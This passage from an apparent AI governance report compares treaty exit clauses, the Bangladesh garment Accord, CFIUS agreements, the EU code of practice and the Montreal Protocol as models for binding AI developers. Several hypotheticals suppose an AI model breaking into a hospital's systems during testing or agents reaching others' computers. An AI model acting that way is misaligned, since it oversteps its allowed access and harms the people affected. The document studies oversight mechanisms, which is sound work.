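Finke would let a state withdraw because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice. The figure comes from a scenario in which a state outside the treaty gets enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts to build a data centre. The fastest completed frontier data centre took about four months to build, so a member that gave notice when construction began would be free to respond by the time the data centre was finished. If there were no such outsider, Finke would leave out the exit clause.

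Four months is a fairly short notice period. Finke places it at the 28th percentile among 86 agreements studied in *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010), so about seven in ten required longer. A shorter period protects the state that leaves, but gives the remaining members less time to find out what it is doing, persuade it to stay, prepare for the consequences or replace inspections that depended on the treaty.

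The case for exit clauses is that without them many governments would not join, or would join and cheat. Finke cites Koremenos and Nau for the view that a right to withdraw encourages governments to take part. Koremenos also argues, in a later book that draws on a random sample of agreements, that detailed provisions of this kind affect when states cooperate and whether the cooperation lasts. An obvious objection is that such an easy exit makes the promise worthless, since a government that can leave when the cap becomes a burden has promised little more than four months' warning.

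An invented example shows how an exit clause could persuade a government to join. The government expects to gain 10 units a year from its rivals' restraint over ten years. It sees a 20% chance that an outsider will catch up after year five, in which case it would lose 150 units a year by staying bound. Without an exit clause, its expected result is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (50 − 750) = −60, so it stays out. If it can leave with four months' notice, its loss in the bad case falls from 750 to 50, its expected result rises to +80, and it joins.

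With a notice period of *n* years, the result is 90 − 30*n*, so this government would accept any notice shorter than three years. Drafters who offered it four months would have set a shorter period than they needed to. If falling behind did ten times as much harm, the government would accept at most 0.3 years, or just under four months. The right notice period depends on how much governments fear falling behind an outsider, so drafters cannot simply copy it from another treaty.

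The historical record partly supports both sides. Seven of the nine entries in Finke's survey had exit clauses that nobody used or that only one state used once, so most members evidently do not leave as soon as it is convenient. But the states that did leave were often the ones that mattered most, and Japan's notice ended the naval limits for everyone. We also cannot tell from the record how many states joined because they could leave, since nearly all the agreements had an exit clause.

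A more recent case closely resembles Finke's scenario. Russia never joined the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines. In 2025, three years after Russia invaded Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave the required six months' notice to leave because they felt threatened by Russia. They had kept to the ban until then, and their notice warned the other parties in a way that secretly stockpiling mines would not have.

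One country's exit from an AI agreement could restart a race, so drafters have more reason to offer an alternative to leaving. A member worried about a non-member could request a higher cap for all parties, and the others would have to vote before the member's withdrawal notice expired. If they agreed, the limit would be looser, but inspectors would keep working in every member state.

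## Contracts that bind developers

When a government leaves a treaty, its developers' duties can lapse soon afterwards, because the legislature is then free to repeal the statute that imposed them. A contract binds the developer itself until the contract ends, even if the government at home changes. A developer could owe safety duties under a contract with a government, which usually has to offer something in return, or under one with other companies and outside organisations such as trade unions. Its suppliers could also refuse to sell it chips or computing power unless it accepts safety conditions and passes them on to its own customers.

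The fullest record of a safety contract like this comes from the clothing industry.

### What the clothing brands signed

On 24 April 2013 Rana Plaza, a building in Dhaka that housed garment factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. According to the Maquila Solidarity Network, a labour rights group, industry auditors had repeatedly inspected the factories involved in virtually every mass-fatality disaster in Bangladesh's garment industry. Brands had promised safety for years, but the low prices they paid encouraged factories to spend little on buildings.

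Three weeks after the collapse, brands and unions signed the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013), a five-year contract. Forty brands and retailers joined at first, along with two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, and eight Bangladeshi unions. By July 2015 there were 220 brands, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. Neither the factories nor the Bangladeshi government were parties. The brands instead promised to use their power as customers:

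- They had to make the factories behind at least 65% of their production in Bangladesh accept full inspection and repairs. The remaining factories got a limited first inspection, and full treatment if it found a high risk.
- They had to require repairs on a fixed schedule, and to require a factory that closed for repairs to keep paying its workers for up to six months.
- They had to negotiate terms that made the repairs affordable for the factory, or help in another way, such as with a loan.
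- They had to warn a supplier that refused to cooperate and, if that failed, stop buying from it.
- They paid for the inspection programme in proportion to their production, up to $500,000 a year each.

A steering committee ran the programme, with up to three seats each for the unions and the brands and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency. The committee appointed a chief inspector who could not work for any company, union or factory. The committee could not interfere with the inspector's schedule or reports unless there was clear evidence of misconduct or incompetence. The factory, its workers' representatives and the brands received each report within two weeks, and the public could read it within six weeks. The external auditors in the White House Accord, by contrast, report to the company's board.

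### Two brands before a tribunal

Under the Accord, a dispute went first to the steering committee, which had 21 days to decide it by majority vote. Either side could then appeal to arbitration, in which private judges chosen by the parties make a binding decision, called an award.

In July and October 2016, IndustriALL and UNI started cases against two global brands, accusing them of letting suppliers miss repair deadlines and of failing to agree terms that made the repairs affordable. The steering committee could not agree on either complaint, and on one of them it split three to three between brand and union representatives.

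The brands then argued that the committee had made no "decision", so there was nothing to appeal. The tribunal rejected this in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 2* (2017). The Accord did not prescribe what a decision had to contain, and the 21-day limit suggested a short procedure. If the brands had won this point, their three representatives could have blocked any case against a brand by voting together.

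*The Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (Levine and Ambast, 2020) notes that the arbitration clause also did not say who would choose the presiding arbitrator if the two sides disagreed. The clause referred to UNCITRAL's model law on arbitration, which is not a set of rules for running a case. Both brands said the clause might be unworkable, but agreed to use UNCITRAL's arbitration rules for these disputes only. A less cooperative company could have spent months disputing who would hear the case. The next version of the Accord named The Hague as the legal seat and the Permanent Court of Arbitration, an intergovernmental body there, as the administrator.

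The tribunal never decided whether the two brands had broken the contract, because both settled, the first in December 2017 and the second in January 2018. The second agreed to pay $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 for a fund to support workers, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Unions reach second settlement under Bangladesh Accord with an apparel brand*. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018) records that the tribunal closed both cases in July 2018, after the brands had met the settlement terms. The tribunal had recognised a genuine public interest in the Accord but kept the brands' names secret, although anyone could look up a factory's structural defects online.

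### Repairs, cut-offs and a rival scheme

*Binding Power* (Anner, 2018) reports that by March 2018, inspectors had found 131,953 hazards in 1,621 factories and verified that 97,235 of them (74%) had been repaired. Inspectors had recommended temporarily evacuating 50 buildings, and brands had stopped buying from 96 factories that failed to make repairs. The programme cost about $11 million a year and employed 94 engineers. However, 1,247 factories had missed their original deadlines, and 823 still lacked adequate fire alarms.

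The work continues under later agreements. The RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) counts 156,325 findings at 1,773 factories up to 30 June 2026, with 81% verified as corrected. The correction rate is just over half for fire alarms and fire suppression systems, and 13% for boilers, where regular follow-up inspections began only in June 2025.

Anner attributes the Accord's success to five features. Unions helped write and govern the contract, buyers shared the cost, the duties were legally binding, the findings were public, and there was enough money for engineers. A rival scheme makes it harder to judge how much the Accord's legal force mattered. Walmart, Gap and other North American companies set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which gave unions no right to take a brand to arbitration. Devex's *5 years after Rana Plaza, worker safety has improved*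 reports that factories in the Alliance had fixed 90% of their problems, compared with 84% in the Accord, and that the Alliance had cut off 168 suppliers.

The two schemes covered different factories and may have counted repairs differently, so the six-point gap means little. Both could threaten a factory with the loss of many customers at once, and this threat was probably the main reason factories made repairs. Arbitration made it costly for brands to stop using the threat. A government programme covered the factories that supplied neither group. It inspected 1,549, closed 513 as unsafe and later reported working with only 754.

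The Accord did less about prices. Anner found that the price of trousers exported to the United States fell by 13% after Rana Plaza, although the brands that signed the Accord had promised to pay enough for safe buildings. This doesn't prove a breach, because many American buyers had never joined. Whether terms are "financially feasible" is also much more open to dispute than whether a factory has removed a lockable gate from its fire exit, which an inspector can see.

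### When the host state objects

Courts can still restrict a private contract in the country where it operates. Bangladesh's High Court froze the planned extension of the Accord in 2017 and questioned its legality, according to Ecotextile News. The dispute ended in May 2019, when the country's highest court accepted a deal between the Accord and the factory owners' association. Just Style reported that the Accord could operate for another 281 working days before handing its work to a national body, the RMG Sustainability Council. Brands, unions and factory owners now govern the council together, and the brands still have obligations to the unions under a separate contract.

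| Agreement | Brands | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Accord, 2013 | 40 at first, 220 by July 2015 | Five years |
| Transition Accord, 2018 | More than 190 | Three years |
| International Accord, 2021 | More than 175 in the first year | Replaced in 2023 |
| International Accord, 2023, with separate terms for Bangladesh and Pakistan | 300 by September 2026 | Three years, then automatic renewal for three more |

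The 300 brands buy from more than 2,000 factories with over 3.4 million workers, according to the International Accord. The Accord has gained members over 13 years of binding duties, which few voluntary safety schemes have done, and this growth is evidence against the common worry that legal liability deters companies. Liability did deter some at first, including Walmart and Gap, which objected to the Accord's dispute provisions.

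### Awards that foreign courts enforce

If a tribunal in The Hague orders a Swedish brand to pay for repairs and the brand refuses, the unions can take the award to a Swedish court, which has to enforce it without rehearing the case. This duty comes from the New York Convention of 1958, which covers foreign arbitration awards and has more than 170 parties. The Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights* (2013) made this point two days after the collapse, about an earlier memorandum that a few companies and unions had drafted. No treaty on ordinary court judgments has nearly as many members, so an award can usually be enforced in more countries than a judgment.

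A court can refuse enforcement only on a short list of grounds, such as an invalid agreement to arbitrate or one side having had no chance to present its case. It can also refuse if local law does not allow arbitrators to decide the subject, or if enforcement would violate the country's public policy.

Courts differ on how broadly to interpret public policy. An American company building a paperboard mill in Egypt abandoned the work when Egypt broke off relations with the United States during the 1967 war. When the Egyptian owner won an award, the company argued that loyalty to American foreign policy had required it to leave. In 1974 a federal appeals court in New York enforced the award, holding that public policy covers only the most basic notions of morality and justice. India's Supreme Court took a broader view in 2020. An Indian cooperative had agreed in 1980 to export groundnuts to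 a Swiss company, but the Indian government refused permission for the shipment. The court held that enforcing an award against the cooperative would violate Indian public policy.

An award in an AI dispute could face the same obstacle. If a tribunal ordered a developer in A to let foreign testers examine a model's weights, and A prohibited exporting them, a court in A would almost certainly refuse to enforce the order. It might still enforce an award of damages, at least if it followed the New York court. The convention helps less when the losing party is a state, because most of a state's property abroad is immune from seizure. In 2014 arbitrators ordered Russia to pay more than $50 billion to shareholders of the oil company Yukos, who have been looking for assets to seize ever since.

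Some parties to the convention apply it only to disputes that their law regards as commercial. A developer could claim that a promise to protect the public is not a commercial matter. The contract can reduce this risk by stating that the parties regard their relationship as commercial.

### Conditions passed down from chips to customers

Brands had power over factories because they could easily buy shirts elsewhere. Most customers of a frontier developer have few alternatives, and losing one would hardly hurt the developer. The developer's chip and cloud computing suppliers have more power, because there are few of them and it cannot train a model without them.

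In a simple version, a chip maker sells to the cloud provider in Singapore on the condition that the provider rents large clusters only to developers with a current safety certificate. The provider puts this condition into its own terms. The developer gets its certificate, and its licence requires business customers to limit what their AI agents can access. The freight company in Germany, as one of those customers, has to keep its booking agents away from other people's computers.

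Each company makes its promise only to its direct supplier. If the freight company removes the limits, the chip maker has no claim against it and may never find out. Suppliers would therefore need to check compliance at every step. *Verifying The Stack* (2026), a white paper from the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, argues that coalitions of allied countries will increasingly depend on verifiable assurance across chips, cloud services and models.

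Suppliers also have commercial reasons not to enforce safety conditions. A brand lost very little by dropping one factory, but a cloud provider that cuts off a frontier developer may lose one of its largest customers. Google and Microsoft both rent out computing power and develop models, so they would be policing their competitors or themselves. If a developer owns its data centres, only the chip maker has leverage over it, and that leverage weakens once the chips have arrived. Suppliers would probably enforce the conditions only if someone could compel them to, as the unions could compel the brands.

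### What foreign investors have to sign

Governments have bound private companies to enforceable safety terms outside AI. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses. If a purchase could harm national security, the committee can make the companies sign a mitigation agreement before it clears the deal. The agreement might require them to keep customers' data in the United States, appoint a government-approved security officer, or give an outside monitor access to their systems.

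Companies sign mitigation agreements because the US president can block the deal or undo it afterwards. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) describes how the president ordered the Chinese company Suirui to give up Jupiter Systems, an American business, and how the Justice Department sued to enforce the order. Companies can also be fined for breaking an agreement. In 2024 the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States announced a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile, which had failed to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and to report some of that access promptly.

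*Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by Connor Martin for the Council on Foreign Relations, compares the White House Accord with the mitigation agreements of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). Martin is a former deputy director of the committee at the Treasury. By law, a mitigation agreement must be effective, verifiable, and open to monitoring and enforcement. In the accord, the six AI companies wrote that they "believe" each company "should" adopt four layers of controls. Martin says that any government lawyer would strike both words from a CFIUS agreement, because nobody could show that a signatory had broken a commitment worded that way. The companies used "will" only for a promise to meet regularly about standards.

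Martin thinks better wording would not be enough, because the companies' incentives matter more. A developer that moves staff and computing power from capability work to safety gives up revenue, and has a business reason to do so only if safety failures cost it more than falling behind. A mitigation agreement changes that calculation, which the accord did not, because the company loses the deal if it refuses to sign and risks a penalty if it breaks the terms.

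CFIUS cannot simply do the same for AI, because its powers depend on a foreign investment. A developer with only American owners, or with foreign investors who hold small passive stakes, may never have to deal with it. Heifetz and Grotto argue in *CFIUS and America First Investment* that the review process also raises the cost of capital for start-ups, partly because some foreign investors keep their stakes below 10% to avoid it.

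The US government has direct agreements with AI developers. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models, according to Mediafax's *SUA vor testa modelele AI înainte de lansare*. The centre said it had completed about 40 evaluations, but officials did not reveal which models it had tested or what changes they had negotiated to the agreements. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a developer could refuse a test or ignore its result. To copy CFIUS, the government would have to require developers to sign enforceable terms before they could get something they want, such as a contract, a data centre permit or access to federal computers.

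### The EU code of practice

The European Union instead lets companies choose how to comply with duties they already have. The AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to document them and to respect copyright. Makers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The voluntary code of practice covers these duties in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter requires a developer to set out in advance how it will judge whether a risk is acceptable, give the EU's AI Office a report on each model and, in many cases, seek outside evaluation. If a model may have contributed to serious disruption of critical infrastructure, the developer must submit its first incident report within two days.

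*The Week in AI Governance*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Mistral, Aleph Alpha and Cohere among the companies that committed to the code in the summer of 2025. Microsoft and Amazon signed too. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the others overreach, especially on copyright. Meta refused to sign any of it, arguing that the code went beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer signed.

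A developer that rejects the code must still comply with the Act and has to find its own way of proving that it does. This applies to Meta, and to xAI on transparency and copyright. The UN sales convention is different, because a company can avoid its rules by excluding it from a contract.

This became more important on 2 August 2026, when the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require changes, take the model off the EU market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signing changes how the Commission uses these powers:

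| | Signed the code | Did not sign |
|---|---|---|
| What the Commission checks | Whether the developer keeps to the code | Whether the developer's own methods satisfy the Act |
| Requests for information | Fewer, since the code already requires regular reports | Probably more |
| If the Commission imposes a fine | It may reduce the fine because the developer followed the code | No such allowance |
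| Basis of a breach | The AI Act | The AI Act |

Signing the code does not create a contract, so customers and hospitals cannot sue a developer for breaking it. The fines may also be small compared with the money at stake. Martin cites a leaked filing that put Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $4.6 billion. The maximum fine, 3% of revenue, would be $138 million, while the company's operating loss that year was $8 billion. But the cap rises with revenue, and losing access to the EU market would cost much more than the fine.

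### Rivals, buyers and refusers

Competition law is a serious obstacle to contracts among developers. If the leading companies agreed to delay their next models, customers would have fewer products to choose from, which is the usual effect of a cartel. A safety motive is a weak defence in the United States. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding by its members. The society argued that low bids led to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to weigh that argument against the benefits of competition.

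Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked the government to waive antitrust rules so that developers can cooperate on safety. Martin thinks that Trump's signature on the accord could be read as a hint that federal enforcers will not act against such cooperation. A hint would not protect the companies from customers and rivals, who can sue for three times their losses, or from state governments and the next administration. An agreement on common tests is legally much safer than one on release dates, especially if an independent inspector runs the tests and the developers exchange no commercial plans. Developers would probably need a statute to agree on a pause.

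If someone buys a developer's shares, its contracts continue because the company is still the same legal person. But another company can hire the developer's staff and license its technology without taking on its contracts. In 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the AI company Inflection and paid to license its models, without buying the company. If Inflection had owed safety duties by contract, those duties would have stayed with a firm that had lost most of its engineers. The Accord's investigators faced a version of this problem, and the brand and union members agreed that one of the two accused brands was responsible for a former subsidiary. The contract should settle in advance who is responsible after such changes.

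A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot switch off the copies. It can attach a licence that forbids dangerous uses, but a criminal who downloads a copy will ignore it. A contract that binds the developer therefore has to take effect before publication. According to Gizmodo's *While AI Keeps Going Rogue, Trump's Safety Theater Makes No Sense*, the US government's August 2026 framework for assessing models before release covers only companies that keep their models proprietary, so it leaves out developers that publish weights.

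Some developers will refuse to sign any contract. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) quotes a clause in the June order stating that the order does not authorise mandatory licensing for new models. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) interprets this as ruling out an AI equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration. Without a licence requirement, a reluctant developer will be bound by a contract only if its suppliers, large customers or insurers insist on one. The factories outside the Accord and the Alliance show what can happen to those the contracts do not cover.

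### Whether the hospital can sue

The garment workers could not enforce the Accord themselves because it provided for disputes "between the parties", and they were not parties. They could complain to the inspector, who had received 571 complaints by March 2018, and the unions could start an arbitration. Nobody could claim compensation under the Accord for an injury.

Some of the people harmed at Rana Plaza relied on general law to sue the Canadian retailer Loblaw, whose clothes came from a factory in the building, and lost. Loblaw had a code of conduct for its suppliers and had paid an auditor to inspect the factory. The Ontario courts applied Bangladeshi law, found that Loblaw had owed the workers no duty of care and dismissed the case. An appeal failed in 2018. The hospital in D could also lose if it sued a cloud provider that had merely adopted a safety policy.

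A contract can give outsiders the right to enforce its terms. Under a 1999 English statute, an outsider can enforce a term if the contract expressly allows it, or if the term is meant to benefit the outsider and nothing shows that the parties didn't want the outsider to enforce it. The contract must identify the outsider by name or description. A description such as "any hospital whose systems a covered model enters without permission" would probably be enough. American courts also let people enforce a contract if the parties intended it to benefit them, but are often reluctant to find that intention unless the contract states it.

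Developers have reason to leave out such a term, since it would expose them to claims from strangers all over the world. They might accept it if their liability were capped and insurance were compulsory. A cheaper alternative, modelled on the Accord, is for an association of hospitals to sign the contract and enforce it for its members, as the unions did. The association would have the money and expertise to start a case, and it could act before anyone had suffered damage.

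### Clauses for a developer contract

If the developer, its cloud provider and an international association of hospitals signed a contract governed by English law, these clauses would address most of the difficulties above.

| Subject | Possible term | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | The developer shall not deploy a covered model until the inspector has certified the tests in the annex | "Should" and "believe" |
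| Deployment | Includes internal use, and any test from which the model could reach outside systems | Break-ins during testing |
| Inspector | A committee with equal seats for developers and outsiders appoints the inspector, who publishes findings within six weeks, leaving out details that would help attackers | Auditors who answer to the company |
| Open weights | Before publishing weights, the developer shall test the model with its safeguards removed | Copies that nobody can recall |
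| Incidents | The developer shall report a serious incident to the inspector and any known victim within 72 hours | Victims who never learn the cause |
| Remedies | A warning, then a freeze on new releases, then suspension of computing power, plus payment from a deposit | Penalties that are too weak or too drastic |
| Disputes | UNCITRAL rules, seat in The Hague, a named body to appoint arbitrators; a tied committee vote counts as a decision; the relationship is commercial | The gaps in the Accord's clause |
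| Transfer | Nobody may acquire or license the weights without accepting the contract | Buyers who take the model and leave the duties |
| Outsiders | People and organisations that a covered model harms may claim from compulsory insurance, and later amendments cannot remove claims that already exist | Victims without rights |
| Competition | The parties shall not exchange prices, customer lists or release plans | Cartel claims |
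| Exit | Two years' notice, with the duties continuing for every model already certified | A developer that signs, gains trust and leaves |

The deposit has to be large enough to deter cheating. In an invented example, a developer earns an extra €200 million by releasing a model a month early without the tests, and the inspector has a 40% chance of finding out. Cheating is profitable on average unless the penalty exceeds €500 million, because 40% of €500 million is €200 million. English courts will not enforce an agreed sum that is out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest in performance, and a court might doubt that an association of hospitals has an interest worth €500 million. Raising the chance of discovery would help more than raising the penalty. If giving the inspector access to the developer's computing logs raised that chance to 90%, a penalty of about €222 million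 would be enough.

Suspending computing power avoids the argument about sums, but it also cuts off every honest customer of the model. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts how two of the most capable American models went offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026 because of the US government. A contract can set out smaller steps in advance, such as stopping access for autonomous agents while ordinary users keep theirs.

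If the model breaks into the hospital in D during a test that the inspector had not certified, the hospital claims on the insurance and its association starts an arbitration. The association could enforce an award against the developer's assets in more than 170 countries. If the developer had never signed, the hospital would have only a negligence claim.

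## Inspection, trade restrictions and rewards for joining

A developer that signs no contract has to obey only the law, so the hospital in D depends on whether A's government has joined a treaty and complies with it. If A joins and then ignores its duties, D may have no court to sue in. Even if A has accepted a court's jurisdiction, it can ignore the judgment. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had unlawfully supported rebels in Nicaragua and owed compensation. Nicaragua asked the Security Council to call for compliance, and the United States vetoed the resolution.

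Governments keep most of their treaties, often because they promised only what they already meant to do. A treaty that holds back a profitable industry needs stronger incentives. As with the developer's deposit, a government's incentive to comply depends on the chance that a violation is discovered and how much the government would then lose. Inspections raise the chance of discovery, and trade restrictions raise the penalty. Rewards, such as the cheaper aircraft loans under the Cape Town Convention, give a government a benefit it can lose by breaking the treaty.

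### The Montreal Protocol

In the 1970s chemists worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments signed the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987).

The Protocol limits how much of each chemical a country may produce and consume. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, so a country that makes 100 tonnes, imports 20 and exports 50 has consumed 70. Officials can calculate this from factory and customs records without tracking products such as refrigerators. The original text would have halved CFC use in industrial countries by the end of the century. The parties soon tightened it, requiring those countries to reach zero by 1996,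 apart from uses the parties agreed were essential. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person had until 2010.

The drafters also made sure that the treaty could not take effect without the main consuming countries. It needed at least eleven ratifications, from states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986. An AI treaty could set a similar threshold based on shares of world computing power. The United States could then keep it from taking effect, but a treaty without the United States would achieve little anyway.

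The trade rules appear in UNEP's *Article 4*, published by the UN Environment Programme. From 1990 every party had to ban imports of CFCs from countries outside the Protocol, and from 1993 exports to them. Without these bans, a country could have stayed out, attracted the factories that were closing elsewhere and sold CFCs to the members. With them, it could trade only with other outsiders, and that market shrank each time another country joined. Two further rules close gaps:

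- A country that has not joined can still trade if the parties find that it meets the limits.
- A country that has joined the Protocol but not a later amendment counts as an outsider for the chemicals that the amendment added.

The bans later extended to products that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators. The parties also considered banning products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. They decided in 1993 that this was not feasible, because a customs officer cannot tell how a circuit board was cleaned.

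It is hard to say how many countries joined because of the trade rules. Taiwan, which cannot join because most governments do not recognise it as a state, followed the limits anyway, partly to avoid the bans. But substitutes for CFCs also became available, and money gave poorer countries another reason to join.

China and India stayed out until the parties agreed in 1990 to create a fund. Industrial countries pay into it according to the UN's scale of contributions, and it covers the "agreed incremental costs" of complying, such as the extra cost of converting a refrigerator factory. The fund had a record $965 million for 2024–2026, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The treaty's expert panel estimated that it would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–2029, according to an allAfrica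 article on the negotiations. In November 2026 the parties settled on $695 million, of which only $360 million is new, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda: Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%*. The shortfall could weaken the treaty's limits, because a developing country can give notice that it cannot comply when the money or technology has not arrived. The procedure for dealing with breaches then pauses until the parties have considered the notice.

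An AI treaty could use a similar fund to pay for regulators and testing laboratories in countries that have neither. The fund would be a poor way to persuade countries with leading developers to join, because they are rich and would be paying for it.

### Faster limits and a committee without judges

The Protocol lets the parties tighten limits on a chemical it already covers without new ratification. They must seek consensus first, but if that fails they can decide by two-thirds of those voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The decision binds every party, even those that voted against it, six months after the depositary circulates it. If a treaty used this procedure to lower a cap on training compute, the cap would loosen by a factor of about 1.7 during those six months, at the threefold yearly gain assumed earlier. The factor under the fastest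 shipping procedure is 4.3. Proposals must also circulate six months before the meeting, so the full delay is closer to a year.

Adding a new chemical to the Montreal Protocol takes an amendment, which binds only the parties that ratify it. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs but are powerful greenhouse gases. Ten years later, 176 of the 198 parties have ratified it, and its trade bans start only in 2033. Drafters of an AI treaty would therefore do well to define its subject broadly at the start, so that later changes count as adjustments, which don't need ratification.

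UNEP's *Annex II* (1998) describes a committee of ten parties that handles breaches. Any party can complain about another in writing, with supporting information. The secretariat can raise a case itself, and a government can report its own failure. The committee looks for an "amicable solution" and can collect information in a country only if that country invites it. It then makes recommendations to the full meeting of the parties. UNEP's *Annex V* allows the meeting to offer help, issue a caution or suspend a party's rights, including its trading rights.

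Governments have reported their own violations of the Montreal Protocol. UNEP's *list of implementation committee recommendations* includes a 2025 case in which Israel disclosed that it had exceeded its 2024 limit of 1.6 tonnes for one group of chemicals by 4.33 tonnes (weighted by damage to ozone). The most serious early case was Russia, which announced in 1995 that it could not stop making CFCs on time. The parties restricted its exports. Donor countries paid to close its factories, which a court could not have done even if it had found Russia in breach, and production ended in 2000.

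A weakness of this gentle approach is that the committee depends on governments to fill its seats. The parties settled the committee's membership only at an extraordinary meeting in July 2026, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

### What the air showed

The parties have phased out 99.5% of the chemicals that damage ozone, according to KT Press. The size of the ozone hole is a noisier measure of progress because weather also affects it. WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency, ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, yet the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, at 10.5 million square miles. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) quotes a scientist's estimate that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chemical levels of 2000. Recovery over Antarctica should take until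 the 2060s or 2070s.

Scientists can also check the parties' reports by sampling the air. In 2018 they found that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although every country had supposedly stopped making it. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. Reported emissions of another gas, HFC-23, still do not match what instruments detect.

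Air samples can also reveal a loophole. The Protocol does not limit chemicals that factories use up as raw material for other products, because it assumes that hardly any escapes. According to IIR's *feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery of the ozone layer*, Reimann and colleagues (2026) projected that 3.6% of the amount produced would escape, seven times the earlier estimate of 0.5%, which could delay the recovery of the ozone layer outside the polar regions by 6 to 11 years. An exemption for AI models that only their developer uses could fail in the same way if drafters assumed that nothing dangerous escapes from a laboratory.

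Monitoring stations in other countries cannot detect a training run, so an AI treaty would lack the Protocol's best safeguard against false reports. Its members would have to inspect the buildings where training takes place.

### Nuclear safeguards: a treaty and then an agreement

The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty faced the same problem, because a country can hide enough plutonium for a bomb in a small container. Article III requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, which are checks that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons. Each of these states sets out the details in a separate agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The state must start negotiating by the time it joins the treaty, and the agreement must be in force within 18 months.

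Most of these agreements follow one model. The state keeps accounts of its nuclear material and reports them to the agency. Inspectors then visit to weigh and sample the material, and they leave cameras and seals behind. They aim to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" soon enough for other governments to react. A significant quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

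Separate safeguards agreements kept technical detail out of the treaty, where changing it would have needed a new round of ratifications, but they also let states delay. North Korea, whose later withdrawal is still in dispute, joined the treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in 1992. Under these agreements, inspectors mainly checked what a state had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while the agency was inspecting its declared sites. In 1997 the agency's board approved an additional protocol that gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared places. Each state has to accept the protocol separately, and around 140 have done so.

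The five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers do not have to accept safeguards, though they have volunteered some civilian sites for inspection. The countries with leading AI developers would probably ask for a similar exemption, and granting it would leave out the countries that most need inspecting.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency responds to breaches. The agency cannot punish countries itself, but its 35-member board, which reserves 13 seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology, can refer cases to the UN Security Council. After an opposition group exposed secret Iranian nuclear work in 2002, inspectors confirmed violations and the Council imposed sanctions. Iran accepted limits and closer monitoring in a 2015 deal in exchange for sanctions relief.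 The United States left the deal and restored its sanctions in 2018, although inspectors were reporting that Iran complied. Iran then began to exceed the limits. A country has little reason to keep its commitments if another government can withdraw the reward even when that country complies.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. Members share information voluntarily, consult one another about suspicions, and can complain to the Security Council, where the accused state may hold a veto. The Soviet Union, which had helped draft the convention, built a large secret weapons programme while it was a member. Wasil and colleagues note that defectors exposed the programme.

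Governments tried to add a verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) attributes the failure partly to disputes over trade secrets, research on defence against biological weapons, and export controls. The technology made these disputes harder to resolve because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, whereas a missile silo is large, stays in place and has one use.

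The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that inspectors can check an ordinary industry. They visit chemical plants routinely, and a member can also demand a challenge inspection of another member at 12 hours' notice. But in the convention's first 25 years no member demanded one, perhaps because an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser. An AI treaty would do better to make short-notice visits routine, at randomly chosen sites, so that no member has to accuse another.

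Daley places AI training between the two extremes. A cluster of thousands of advanced chips is a visible industrial plant that needs power and cooling, but its computations are as hard to observe as the contents of a fermenter.

### Certifying countries

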